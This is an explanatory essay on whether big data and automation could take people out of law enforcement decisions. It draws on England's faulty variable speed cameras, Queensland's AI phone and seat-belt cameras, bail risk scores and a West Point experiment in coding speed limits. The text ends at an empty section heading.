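# Could big data and automation remove people from law enforcement decisions?

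## The claim and the decisions it covers

Police forces and courts have used machines to help apply the law for decades. A speed camera measures a car's speed, a database links a number plate to a name, and in some American courts a computer program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss the next hearing. Automation here means giving machines some of the work that police officers, prosecutors and judges used to do. "Big data" is a looser term. *Using Big Data for Legal and Law Enforcement Decisions* (Bennett Moses and Chan, 2014), an early survey, uses it for operations on large datasets that produce generalisations and predictions, which then influence decisions in law and policing.

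Some people expect the trend to remove officers and judges from the process entirely, or nearly so. The strongest form of the claim is that machines should detect offences, decide cases and impose penalties, and people should step in only when something unusual turns up. Its supporters argue that much of what officers and judges do is compare facts with a law and pick a consequence. They say a machine with enough data and a good method of analysis can do that in seconds, at almost no cost per case, and for every case instead of the few that come to a person's attention. It would also apply the same test at the start and end of a long day. They accept that it may pick up prejudice from its data, but argue that an auditor can look for that by running thousands of test cases through it, which is much harder to do with a judge.

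Hardly anyone has defended all of that at once. Different people have argued for different parts of it.

### Who has made the claim

The statistical part is the oldest. In 1949 the American lawyer Lee Loevinger proposed "jurimetrics", the study of law by scientific observation. According to Bennett Moses and Chan, he wanted to learn about law by watching what judges do rather than retracing their reasoning. By 2013 the idea had funding. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, gave a TED talk in favour of deciding bail (release before trial) on "an objective, scientific measure of risk". The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, wanted every judge to have such a tool, when fewer than one in ten US jurisdictions used one. It promised safer communities, smaller prison budgets and a fairer system.

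Popular Science gave a more lurid version in *Should We Use Big Data To Punish Crimes Before They're Committed?* (2013), which opens with police arresting a man for a murder he is about to commit, a scene familiar from the film *Minority Report*. Even Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, enthusiasts for data who wrote the book *Big Data*, called "penalties based on propensities" a new menace, in a passage that Bennett Moses and Chan quote.

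*The Law and Big Data* (Devins, Felin and colleagues, 2017) argues against legal academics who claimed that machine analysis of huge amounts of data would fit each law to its purpose and so cut out "human bias, incompetence, and error". Some of those academics wanted to replace general statutes with "microdirectives", automated instructions for one person in one situation.

The most confident recent statement from someone in office came from Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he predicted that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. He said they will do so at first only where the parties agree, but that parties will soon agree routinely because the machine is so much quicker and cheaper. A few months later, in *Speech by the Master of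 the Rolls* (2026), he added that machine decisions may in time become more reliable than human ones. He pointed to eBay, which settles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention.

Vos was speaking mainly about civil justice, and his examples included compensation for injury and the valuation of shares. A dispute over an eBay refund can't send anyone to prison, and buyers and sellers choose to use the site. The figure is decent evidence that people will tolerate machine decisions about small sums, but we can infer little from it about arrest or sentencing.

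Kolt (2026) takes the claim furthest in *Superintelligence and Law*. He expects AI agents, programs that pursue goals over time with little supervision, to become "producers and enforcers of law" as they take over writing, interpreting and administering it. He leaves open when this might happen and acknowledges that the signs of it so far have drawn heavy criticism.

### The chain of decisions

A criminal case is a series of decisions, and taking people out means something different at each one.

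| Decision | Who usually makes it | What a machine might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or where to watch | Police commanders and patrol officers | A map of likely crime locations, or a list of likely offenders |
| Whether an offence occurred | A police officer, then a prosecutor | A measurement, such as a car's speed |
| Who did it | A police officer or detective | A match with a number plate, a face or a record |
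| Whether to stop, arrest or charge | A police officer; for charges, often a prosecutor | An estimate of the chance that this person is involved in a crime |
| Whether to release before trial | A judge or magistrate | A risk score, a number estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss court or be rearrested |
| Whether to convict | A magistrate, judge or jury | A finding from the documents |
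| What sentence to impose | A judge or magistrate | A recommended penalty, or a fixed fine |
| What happens on appeal | More senior judges | A search for errors, or a draft ruling |

Some of these decisions have a right answer that someone can check, such as whether a car was doing 58 mph. Others depend on forecasts, which can be checked only later and in part. A court learns whether the people it released came back to court, but never learns what the people it locked up would have done. Sentencing decisions have no right answer to check against, because judges who agree on every fact can still disagree on what the offender deserves.

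Mistakes also carry over from one decision to the next, so a wrong match can lead to a wrong arrest. Bennett Moses and Chan warn of a slower version, in which police concentrate on a neighbourhood singled out by a statistical profile and the initial correlation becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Automation can also combine several decisions into one. Mann's *Automation*, a 2025 survey of the subject, borrows an example from the criminologist Pat O'Malley in which a camera detects an offence, a database links the number plate to a person, and a fine goes out in the post. Watching, policing, judging and punishing become a single event with no officer or judge involved. Mann doubts that even this system should be called "automated", because people conceived, built and authorised it, perhaps to make roads safer and perhaps to raise money. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the people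 who approved the camera made a decision about drivers in general and did not consider the individual driver's case.

John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, offered a way to sort these decisions at a 2018 Dublin workshop for criminal justice researchers, and wrote it up on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He argued that societies get people to follow rules in two ways. They can "detect and enforce", finding breaches afterwards and punishing them, partly to deter others, or they can "predict and prevent", anticipating a breach and stepping in first. Charging and convicting fall under the first strategy, while police prediction lists and much of the decision about release before trial fall under the second.

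Danaher thought automation would push policing towards prevention, and illustrated this with an example from the legal theorist Roger Brownsword. Members of a golf club keep driving their carts over a flowerbed. The committee makes a rule with a penalty, then installs a surveillance camera, which helps a little. Finally it installs a satellite tracking system that disables any cart that gets near the flowers. There are then no offences for anyone to police or judge, but drivers also lose the choice whether to obey, which Danaher treats as a loss of "freedom to fail". Elizabeth Joh, a law professor whom he cites, expects future cities to build preferred rules into their streets in a similar way.

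Danaher also distinguished jobs from tasks. A police officer's job combines many tasks, such as patrolling, investigating and filling in forms, and machines take over individual tasks. He was therefore fairly sure that officers would need different skills. He was least sure that many would lose their jobs, because police unions are strong and the public probably wants human officers. He described his remarks as provocative and not robustly defended, and they are more useful for laying out the issues than as evidence. But the distinction matters for the claim because a force could hand decisions over to machines without employing fewer officers.

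### From advice to automated decision

Danaher distinguished three working relationships between people and machines. With a tool, such as a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot, the person still does the task. In a partnership, the machine does part of the task alone, as when software analyses crime data and police interpret and act on the results. In "usurpation", the machine can do the whole task, even if a person still supervises it.

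That last qualification covers very different kinds of supervision, from examining every case to glancing at a monthly total. More precise terms help, and a hypothetical driver doing 58 mph in a 50 mph zone can illustrate them.

A decision support system gives a score, match or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. An officer's speed gun shows 58 for a passing car. She stops the car, finds a child having an asthma attack in the back seat, and tells the driver to get to hospital. If the device had also recommended a fine, her choice would count as an override, meaning that it departed from the system's recommendation.

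Under human review, a person checks the system's output before it takes effect and can reject it. A camera photographs the car, and a program reads the plate, finds the registered keeper and drafts a penalty notice. An employee looks at the photograph before the notice goes out. He can reject the case if the plate belongs to the lorry alongside, but he will probably never know about the child, because the camera did not record her.

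An automated decision is one that affects a person and that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. For example, a traffic camera and a program may penalize a driver without anyone looking at the photograph. A person considers the case only if the driver writes to complain. The penalty already stands by then, so a right to complain afterwards does not amount to human review.

That definition depends mostly on the word "meaningful", because a person can approve a machine's decisions without properly reviewing them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In remarks that a Bulgarian news site reported under the title *AI искове, AI съдия*, Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, said that people trust the machine because it is usually right, so the danger grows as the machine improves,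 and the human in the loop gradually becomes a rubber stamp. Workload has the same effect. In his August speech, Vos imagined a judge with 1,000 machine decisions to approve, and thought that pressure of time and money would inevitably lead the judge to approve them. The system may then be making the decisions in practice, even though the judge formally reviews them.

Checking also takes skill, and people lose skills they stop using. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, a UCLA Law Review article, examines what will follow as police officers lose theirs. Lord Sales has the same worry about lawyers. According to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he said that juniors learn which cases matter by reading 50 of them, and that the greater long-term danger is people losing the ability to tell whether the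 machine is wrong. These are forecasts rather than measurements, but if they are right, a system that starts with real human review will drift towards automated decisions without anyone choosing it.

Facial recognition also blurs the boundary between supporting a decision and making one. Mann reports that Pete Fussey and colleagues, who studied its use by police, prefer to call it "assisted" because officers still decide whether to stop the person the software picks out. Whether a system supports a decision or makes it therefore depends on what people do with its output, so a description of the software is not enough to classify it.

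### Rules, standards and discretion

How much of the chain a machine could take over depends partly on how the law is written. A rule, such as a 50 mph speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with due care", leaves it to judgement. A sensor seems able to apply the speed limit, but no instrument measures due care, which depends on the rain, the children on the pavement and what a sensible driver would have done. In 1949 Loevinger complained that legal terms "are almost all vague verbalizations" and concluded that there was nothing in them to put into a machine.

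Machine learning offers a way around this. The programmer gives the machine past cases with their outcomes, and it works out a formula that links the two. Bennett Moses and Chan point out that the formula is still a kind of rule, often a very complicated one. A legislator or court chooses the factors in a legal rule because they ought to matter, while the learning program selects factors because they correlate with the outcome. If shoe size correlated with missing a court date, the formula could include it. Some statisticians would accept that, but Bennett Moses and Chan call it unjust.

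Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose whether and how to apply a law in a given case. The officer who sent the driver on to hospital had no doubt about the speed limit or the driver's speed, but she chose not to enforce the limit. Danaher, drawing on Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, asks whether anyone would want a fine for every breach of a speed limit, and suggests that some inefficiency in enforcement has value. Perfect enforcement, in which every breach is detected and punished without leniency, would be new even if the wording of the law stayed the same.

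### Base rates

Even an accurate system also produces many false positives, or cases it flags by mistake, when it searches for something rare. This happens because the base rate, which is how common the thing is among all the cases examined, is low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. The program catches 99% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, which would be impressive.

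- It flags 99 of the 100 fraudulent claims.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest claims, which is 999 people.
- So it flags 1,098 claims in all, and 99 of those, or 9%, are frauds.

The program classifies 99% of all claims correctly, yet ten of every eleven people whom it accuses are innocent. (A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide.) In general:

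share of flags that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Now suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent. The same program flags 9,900 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones, so 92% of its accusations are right. A developer who tests a tool on a sample full of known frauds can therefore report excellent results, while an agency that runs it on everybody can still accuse mostly innocent people.

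The remedy is to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, which requires people. A small team could handle the 1,098 flags. If the agency cuts that team to save money, the 999 honest claimants who were flagged have to prove their own innocence.

### Whether a machine could decide, and whether it may

Opponents of the claim make three main objections, which concern accountability, discretion and displaced judgement.

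When an officer arrests the wrong person, a court can question the officer, and her superiors can discipline her. When a system makes the decision, the police, the software company and whoever entered the data can each blame the others, which Danaher calls a responsibility gap. Audrin Mathe, the official quoted in iAfrica's *‘Responsibility Cannot Be Delegated to an Algorithm,’ Namibian Justice Official Tells OECD* (2026), raised this objection and added that people should know when AI is in use and be able to challenge the outcome.

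Legislators write many laws assuming that officers and judges will let some breaches go, so a machine that punishes every breach enforces those laws more harshly than the legislators expected.

The person who signs a decision may not have made it. If they always approve the automated recommendation, their review protects nobody and makes the machine's decision look like a human one.

People often confuse two questions. The first is whether a machine could decide as well as an officer or a judge. Tests can partly answer this factual question if they compare the machine with real officials rather than perfect ones. Vos is right that people are biased too, and that it would be illogical to hold AI to a different standard. The second question is whether a machine is permitted to decide, which concerns law and legitimate authority.

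Vos thinks machines will match judges, but he opposes machine-made judicial decisions without the fully informed consent of the parties. Lord Sales would consider automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where both sides agree. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, considers AI a valuable tool for summarising material but says it should never displace the human role of judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). The judiciary's official position is that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" and that the judge remains fully accountable (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). Showing that a program makes fewer mistakes than judges would not refute that position.

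Vos's compromise depends largely on consent, which is hard to carry over into criminal law. Two companies can agree to let a program value their shares, but a suspect does not ordinarily agree to be a suspect. Someone who faces months of waiting for a human verdict also has little free choice when offered a quick one from a machine.

### Early doubts about objectivity

Legal scholars were questioning the claim before most of these systems had a track record. Bennett Moses and Chan allowed that the methods could work, citing a contest in which a fairly simple program forecast US Supreme Court decisions correctly 75% of the time, against 59% for elite lawyers and law professors, although people had to give the program facts such as the political direction of the lower court's ruling. But they argued that faith in the objectivity of big data is often misplaced. People choose the dataset, "clean"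 it by removing errors and odd values, and select the algorithm, and each choice can skew the result. Missing data can also mislead. For example, fires attended by more fire engines tend to do more damage, so an analyst without data on the size of each fire might conclude that the engines caused the damage.

Their best example involves almost no computing. Virginia used a points system for parole that kept men who had abused boys in prison longer than men who had abused girls, because the former reoffended more often. Even if the statistics were sound, the policy implied that abusing boys was the worse crime. By an argument of the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, it could also leave girls less protected than boys, since more of the men who abused girls would be free at any one time. Critics could object because the points were public. They might never have found out about the difference in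 treatment if Virginia had used a complex model trained on thousands of factors.

Bennett Moses and Chan concluded that big data tools can usefully inform human decisions, but that removing people from high-stakes decisions would probably seem inappropriate to both professionals and the public. They explicitly excluded fines that machines issue automatically, so their argument applies mainly to tools that help people decide. They also doubted that adoption was inevitable. Police in Richmond, Virginia, began using predictive analysis in 2003 and reported promising results, but dropped it when a new administration took over.

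Devins and colleagues went further and called the objectivity of big data a myth. They argued that data mean nothing without a theory, and that models built on past data cannot keep up with a legal system in which judges adjust doctrine case by case. They feared a loop in which courts follow the model, their decisions become its new data, and the law drifts towards whatever the model already predicted. Their claim that big data could not create anything new has dated, since AI systems now draft legislation and judicial-style opinions, as Kolt notes. The worry about the loop does not depend on that claim, and more capable systems could make the loop worse by giving more courts reason to follow them. However, the argument was theoretical, with little evidence from working systems.

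Nine cases supply some of that evidence. The first four are traffic cameras, an experiment in writing a speed limit as code, automated findings of fraud and debt, and online conviction. In these, the machine decides or was designed to. The next four are police prediction lists, facial recognition, bail scores, and language models in the role of judge. These systems advise people, or researchers have tested them against people. The law that requires a human decision comes last because its force depends on how much people really decided in the other eight cases.

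## Traffic cameras in England and Queensland

Speeding comes about as close as any criminal offence to one that a machine can judge, because the limit is a rule and most drivers who break it get a standard penalty. There are also far more cars than officers could stop. If a government can take people out of law enforcement anywhere, it should be able to do so on the roads.

Traffic cameras in England and Queensland, Australia, show how far governments have automated law enforcement. On England's smart motorways, electronic signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic, and cameras record drivers who exceed it. In Queensland, cameras photograph passing cars, and software searches the photographs for people holding a phone at the wheel or not wearing a seat belt. In both places, a person decides before a penalty goes out, but the English reviewers see very different evidence from the Australian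 ones.

### From sensor to penalty in England

On England's smart motorways, a traffic management program called MIDAS automatically changes the speed limits on the signs, according to Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra*, an Italian account of the English system. A separate system, the HADECS3X camera supplied by Verra Mobility, measures each car's speed and compares it with the limit. If the car is going too fast, the camera makes a record, and up to this point no person has considered the case.

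The supplier then transfers the data to the police, who decide whether to act on it. If they do, they send a notice of intended prosecution, and the case can end in a speed awareness course (a class that a driver takes instead of a penalty), a fixed fine with points on the driving licence, or a prosecution. Some drivers plead guilty online, without seeing a magistrate.

The police check counts as human review, but its value depends on the data the reviewer receives. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* summarises how Tracy Westall, who led the official review of these cameras, described the division of labour. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A roads, provides the roadside technology and the data. The police make the enforcement decision, relying on the integrity of that data.

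### The camera that lagged behind the sign

That data was sometimes wrong. National Highways began upgrading the cameras in 2019, and an upgraded camera could briefly keep applying the old speed limit after the sign had changed.

Suppose the signs show 40 mph in heavy traffic. The traffic clears, the signs change to 60, and a driver speeds up to 57. She is obeying the law, but a camera that still applies the 40 limit will record her as 17 mph over it. The same lag can help a driver when the limit falls. If the signs drop from 60 to 40 and the camera still applies 60, it will not record a driver doing 55 as speeding. Simon Lightwood, then a transport minister, told Parliament in his December 2025 statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that cameras had also caught some drivers before they had enough time to respond to a new limit.

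Reports disagree about how long the lag lasted. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*, from January 2026, put it at around ten seconds. Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* connected the fault with a ten-second grace period, which should stop a camera from activating just after a limit changes. Later reports gave 17.33 seconds, which Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* called a "programmed delay" between the signs and the cameras. The ten seconds may well be the allowance that drivers were meant to get, and the 17.33 seconds the time that a camera needed to register a new limit.

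Motori Magazine, which gives the longer figure of 17 seconds, also explains why the fault was rare. It says the camera was left on the wrong limit when the signs changed and then changed back within that time. This fits Westall's finding that rapid changes of limit caused the wrong activations. Most of the time a limit stays up for longer than 17 seconds, so the camera catches up.

National Highways found about 2,650 wrong activations between 2021 and 2025, on 154 cameras in 22 police force areas. The same cameras activated about 6 million times in that period, so roughly one activation in 2,300 was wrong. Lightwood pointed out that fewer people were affected, because not every activation led to enforcement. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) put the rate at fewer than two errors a day.

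The 0.04% error rate is far better than that of the fraud-detection example in the previous section, where ten of every eleven people accused were innocent. Radar measures the offence itself, while a fraud program infers it from other facts about the claimant. But the 0.04% covers one known type of error, which National Highways could count only after somebody had told it what to look for.

Ministers also repeated that the affected cameras covered only 0.2% of England's roads. Chris Ames, a journalist who runs a critical transport policy blog, objected to that comparison. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) quotes a parliamentary answer in which the government said the cameras covered 440 miles of road, which is 10% of the 4,500-mile strategic network. Much of the rest of England's road network is country lanes, which were never going to have variable speed limits. The share of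 activations is the fairer measure, and it is low enough that ministers had little need for the 0.2% figure.

### Nine months from the dashcam to the shutdown

Dashcam footage from a member of the public revealed the fault. It showed that the signs and the camera did not match, and that the police had sent a notice of intended prosecution by mistake. Avon and Somerset Constabulary reported the case, on the M5 motorway, to National Highways on 25 January 2025. Westall wrote that the problem could have gone undetected without the footage.

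Both safeguards in the system had weaknesses. Police forces had been receiving these records for about four years, and their checks had not exposed the fault. Drivers had a right to challenge the accusation, but a driver without a dashcam had only her memory to set against an official camera, and few people can swear to what a sign showed ten seconds before they passed it. Many drivers probably assumed that they had misread the sign.

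National Highways at first thought the problem was confined to one location on the M5, as Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction* reported. It told the Department for Transport on 10 September and told ministers on 13 October that the fault was national. Four days later, 265 days after the first report, it instructed the supplier to stop sending variable speed data to the police. At the average rate, the cameras would have produced another 400 to 500 wrong activations over those 265 days.

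Westall found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner. The failings Ames (2026) quotes in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* include little use of data, wrong assumptions about the problem's cause and scale, "voices not heard" and a limited understanding of the technology. Westall concluded that the company's leadership "did not grasp ownership of the issue as swiftly and decisively as it should ...".

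Nearly all of these are management failures, and a government that hopes to spend less on staff should take note of them. The cameras needed employees who understood how two separate systems exchanged data, checked the results for odd patterns and had the authority to stop the whole operation when a police force reported something strange. Such jobs are easy to cut because they seem to produce nothing for years at a time.

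The review was independent of National Highways but less independent of the government. The Department for Transport's terms of reference, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*, describe Westall as one of the department's non-executive directors. She still criticises the company severely, and the department published her report, though Ames complains that ministers had held it since July and released it on a day when another report would dominate the news.

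### Cancelled courses and redress

Police dropped far more cases than the errors had affected. The National Police Chiefs' Council told every affected force to cancel prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had played any part in them. Forces cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions, although most of those drivers had presumably been speeding.

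An officer who misreads a speed gun creates doubt about her own cases, but a fault shared by 154 cameras puts every case from those cameras in doubt until someone can separate the good records from the bad. A single fault in an automated system can therefore wrong a few people and let off many more.

The government promised to refund people wrongly accused on the cameras' evidence, remove their penalty points and take steps to correct any wrongful prosecutions. It had more difficulty with the knock-on costs. Points on a licence can raise the price of car insurance for years, and a driver who collects enough of them loses the licence and perhaps a job. When an MP asked about premiums in January 2026, Lightwood (2026) replied in *Speed Limits* that the police would tell the drivers they notified how to contact National Highways. The Independent reported that Lord Hendy, another transport minister,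 had indicated that drivers might recover such losses if they could prove them. By November the government claimed to have offered redress to everyone it had been able to identify and contact.

Three organisations had a hand in each wrongful notice. The police relied on National Highways, which relied on a supplier and on a Home Office approval. This looks like a case of Danaher's responsibility gap, which showed up mainly as delay because for most of 2025 no one treated the fault as theirs to fix. People did eventually answer for it. A minister apologised to Parliament, the supplier lost its contract, and Nick Harris, the chief executive of National Highways, announced his resignation in January 2026. Ames notes that the announcement came two weeks after the launch of the review, and implies a connection.

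### Type approval and why the Home Office revoked it

Type approval is the Home Office's approval of a model of enforcement device. Justin Madders, the roads minister by the autumn of 2026, said that it allows a camera's data "to be more easily admitted as evidence of fact" in certain legal proceedings. The prosecution therefore doesn't have to prove in every case that the device works. The driver can still dispute the camera's record but has to produce evidence against it.

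Mass enforcement depends on a shortcut like this. If an engineer had to give evidence about the camera each time a driver objected, the police would lose in court much of the time the camera saves them on the road. But the shortcut also means that courts take the device's accuracy largely on trust, so it is harder for a defendant to expose a fault in an approved device than a mistake by an officer, whom a lawyer can cross-examine.

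National Highways tried to repair the system before abandoning it. In December 2025 it had a Home Office-approved fix, which Highways Magazine described as a "data check" to prevent incorrect prosecutions. Ten months later the fix was still not in use, and ministers could not tell Parliament when it would be. Joint testing by National Highways and the Home Office then found a second possible fault that began with the same upgrade.

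The government had no evidence that the second fault had ever affected a real case, and National Highways' modelling put the chance of the circumstances that could cause it at no more than 0.1%. But the Home Office concluded that it could not resolve the problems to its satisfaction in a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026), and it revoked the approval in November 2026. Madders said that ministers would not accept even "a hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. National Highways, which had bought the cameras on condition that they kept their approval, began ending its enforcement contract with Verra Mobility.

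Auto Express took the revocation to mean that prosecutors can no longer use the cameras' evidence, which left the cameras "in effect useless". Madders described the evidence as harder to admit, which does not necessarily mean it is banned, but the distinction makes little practical difference because the enforcement contract is ending. National Highways has replaced the cameras partly with people, by adding traffic officer patrols on the affected stretches, and it also uses existing CCTV to monitor drivers. The police still have mobile cameras and average-speed cameras.

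No police officer could meet the standard that Madders set, or even keep errors below 0.04%, so Vos's argument that it is illogical to judge machines more harshly than people would seem to apply. However, courts can examine an officer's mistakes case by case, while type approval removes much of that examination for millions of camera records at once. It is therefore reasonable to demand more of a camera before approving it. A standard of no hypothetical risk is still hard to defend if anyone means it literally.

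Camera evidence has also failed in bulk outside England. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that an Irish audit found defects in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. In South Australia, the police withdrew 8,383 fines worth about A$4.7 million. According to Tiền Phong's *Úc*, the problem was the timing of a test. The national standard called for it before the mobile cameras began operating each day, but it had taken place while they were already running. The police insisted that the cameras were accurate, and an official called the problem one of technical evidence.

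People had already paid 70,184 mobile camera fines from the same period, and the South Australian police will not refund them. Drivers who trusted the camera and paid promptly did worse than those who had not yet paid. That is a poor result for a system whose low cost depends on most people paying without contesting the fine.

### Queensland's three filters

Queensland's phone and seat belt cameras give software a harder task than measuring speed, because the photographs need interpretation. A dark object in a driver's hand could be a phone or a wallet. The state's Mobile Phone and Seatbelt Technology system, which an outside vendor manages, uses machine learning to interpret the images. The Queensland Audit Office examined the system in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

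Each case goes through three checks before the state issues a fine. The AI first assesses the images and flags possible offences. The vendor's staff then review the flagged cases and discard those that show no offence. Finally, two reviewers working for the state check the remaining cases.

| Stage | Cases it dealt with | Cases that went further | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 208.4 million assessments | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
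| Vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | about 95% |
| Two state reviewers | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | about 17% |

The AI did nearly all of the sorting, leaving the vendor's staff to look at only 1.3% of the 208 million assessments, or about 7,400 a day. If each took ten seconds (an invented figure), the year's work would need about 7,500 hours, or four to five full-time employees. On this evidence, automation can make the human part of enforcement very small compared with the volume of traffic.

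Human review was a small part of the process, but it was essential. About one in 24 of the AI's flags led to a fine. If the state had fined people on the AI's flags alone, it would have issued up to 2.7 million fines instead of 114,000. In almost all of the extra cases, a reviewer had judged that the photograph did not justify a fine.

The AI's operators deliberately set it to flag too many images, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is 96% inaccurate. Software of this kind typically gives each image a confidence score, and its operators choose how high the score must be before the image is flagged. A low threshold catches more of the real offences but also flags many innocent drivers, whom the reviewers then clear. A designer who knew that no one would check the results would set the threshold much higher and accept that more offenders would escape. Having reviewers therefore affects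 which images the software flags as well as what happens to them afterwards.

One photograph can yield several assessments, such as one for a phone and another for a seat belt, so the 208.4 million assessments are not a count of cars or photographs, and the shares removed are only a rough guide to what happened to drivers. The 114,000 fines also include some that the state later withdrew, so a few mistakes, or perhaps a few drivers with good excuses that no camera could record, got past all three filters.

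The most informative number in the table is the 17% of cases that the state's reviewers rejected. The AI had flagged every case they saw and an employee of the vendor had agreed, so reviewers with strong automation bias would have approved nearly all of them. The rejections are good evidence that the reviewers were looking, though they don't prove that the reviewers were right each time. They also suggest that the vendor's staff, who had already removed 95%, were not sufficient by themselves.

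The auditors accepted that human review supported accuracy and fairness, but they were less satisfied with how the state managed the system. The Department of Transport and Main Roads had never carried out a dedicated assessment of the system's ethical risks, and it had not yet assessed whether its safeguards, including human review, were complete and effective. Queensland has required agencies to assess such risks since September 2024, when the cameras were already in use, but a year later the department had still not done so.

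English police are moving towards the same arrangement for phones and seat belts. UNIAN's *AI-powered cameras have detected thousands of traffic violators* describes a two-week trial in the West Midlands in which cameras at two sites recorded about 19,000 suspected offences, over 17,000 of them for seat belts. The police fined nobody because it was a test. When the cameras are in regular use, a person checks every flagged image before the driver gets a warning letter or a notice of prosecution.

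### What a reviewer can see

Judged on the machines alone, England's cameras were far better than Queensland's. About 0.04% of the English cameras' activations were known to be wrong, while about 96% of the Queensland AI's flags did not lead to a fine. Yet England, not Queensland, had to cancel tens of thousands of courses.

Mistakes were easier for reviewers to catch in Queensland because the evidence was in the photograph. A reviewer can see that the "phone" is a wallet, or that the seat belt is there but hard to make out against a dark shirt, and she needs no special knowledge to overrule the software. In England, the police could check that the number plate matched the car, but the camera had applied the wrong speed limit. To find that error, someone would have had to compare the time of the photograph, to the second, with a log of what the sign was showing. Having more reviewers, or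 more careful ones, look at the same records would probably have made little difference.

Human review therefore protects people only against mistakes that the reviewer has the means to notice. Queensland's reviewers would also have no way to tell if the system attached the wrong date or place to a photograph. Reviewers need an independent source of information, such as the sign's own log, or someone needs to test the whole system regularly against known cases. In England, the independent evidence came from a driver who happened to be filming the road.

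Neither kind of reviewer can see much of what a roadside officer would learn by talking to the driver. Whether every breach deserves a penalty is a separate question, and it becomes more pressing as detection gets cheaper.

### Whether cameras make roads safer

This effort is worthwhile only if the cameras prevent injuries, and the evidence that speed cameras do is fairly good. A 2010 Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues, *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, gathered 35 studies. Fatal and serious injury crashes near the cameras fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers thought the studies were of moderate quality at best. A common problem is that authorities tend to install cameras where there have recently been unusually many crashes. The number often falls again even without a camera, so the drop after a camera is installed may be partly due to chance.

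Police inspectors in England and Wales also concluded that cameras reduce serious collisions, but acknowledged that some people suspect the police of using them to raise money. *Roads policing not optional*, a report on an inspection of seven forces, describes weaknesses in human enforcement too, including traffic officers so poorly trained that they could not identify offences involving heavy goods vehicles.

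Australian evidence is less encouraging. An audit in the state of Victoria could not establish a safety benefit. This does not prove there is none, but a government that fines many people for the sake of safety ought to be able to produce figures showing the benefit. The case for catching phone and seat belt offences rests more on the danger of the behaviour. UNIAN's report links 133 deaths in the United Kingdom in 2025 to unworn seat belts and 32 to phones. Those figures show the potential gain but don't measure how much of it cameras achieve.

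Cameras work mainly by deterrence, which depends on what drivers expect to happen. A quick human check of the photograph a day or two later does not weaken that expectation, so safety is no reason to remove the reviewer. The British government relied on the same effect when the 154 cameras stopped sending variable speed data to the police on 17 October 2025. Ministers waited until mid-December to disclose the fault because they feared that drivers would behave differently if they knew.

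## An experiment in writing the speed limit as code

Before a machine can fine a speeding driver, someone has to turn the speed limit into instructions that a computer can follow. That looks like the easy part, because the limit is a number, the car's speed is a number, and the program only has to compare them. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US military academy at West Point, together with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, presented an experiment that tested how easy it is. They called it *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

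### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The team recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and listed the speed limits along the route. They gave this data to 52 programmers, whom Ars Technica described as third-year computer science students at West Point. Each programmer worked independently and had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

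The groups received different instructions. One had to implement "the letter of the law". A programmer could instead aim for the intent of the law, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report from the event where the team presented its results, describes as tolerating minor infractions. The third group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy and which was also explained to the group in person.

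Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an account of the paper on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the same four academics, put the possible total for a typical driver at over 500 tickets in the hour. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none. A careful driver would also have been ticketed, because the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

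Afterwards the experimenters asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The 500 tickets are an extreme result from students without legal training, and no government would keep such a program running for long. Some of the spread also comes from the different instructions, so it does not measure how much reasonable programmers would disagree given the same instructions. But a real government would also have to choose what instructions to give, and the experiment shows how much the number of tickets depends on that choice.

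### What the speed limit leaves open

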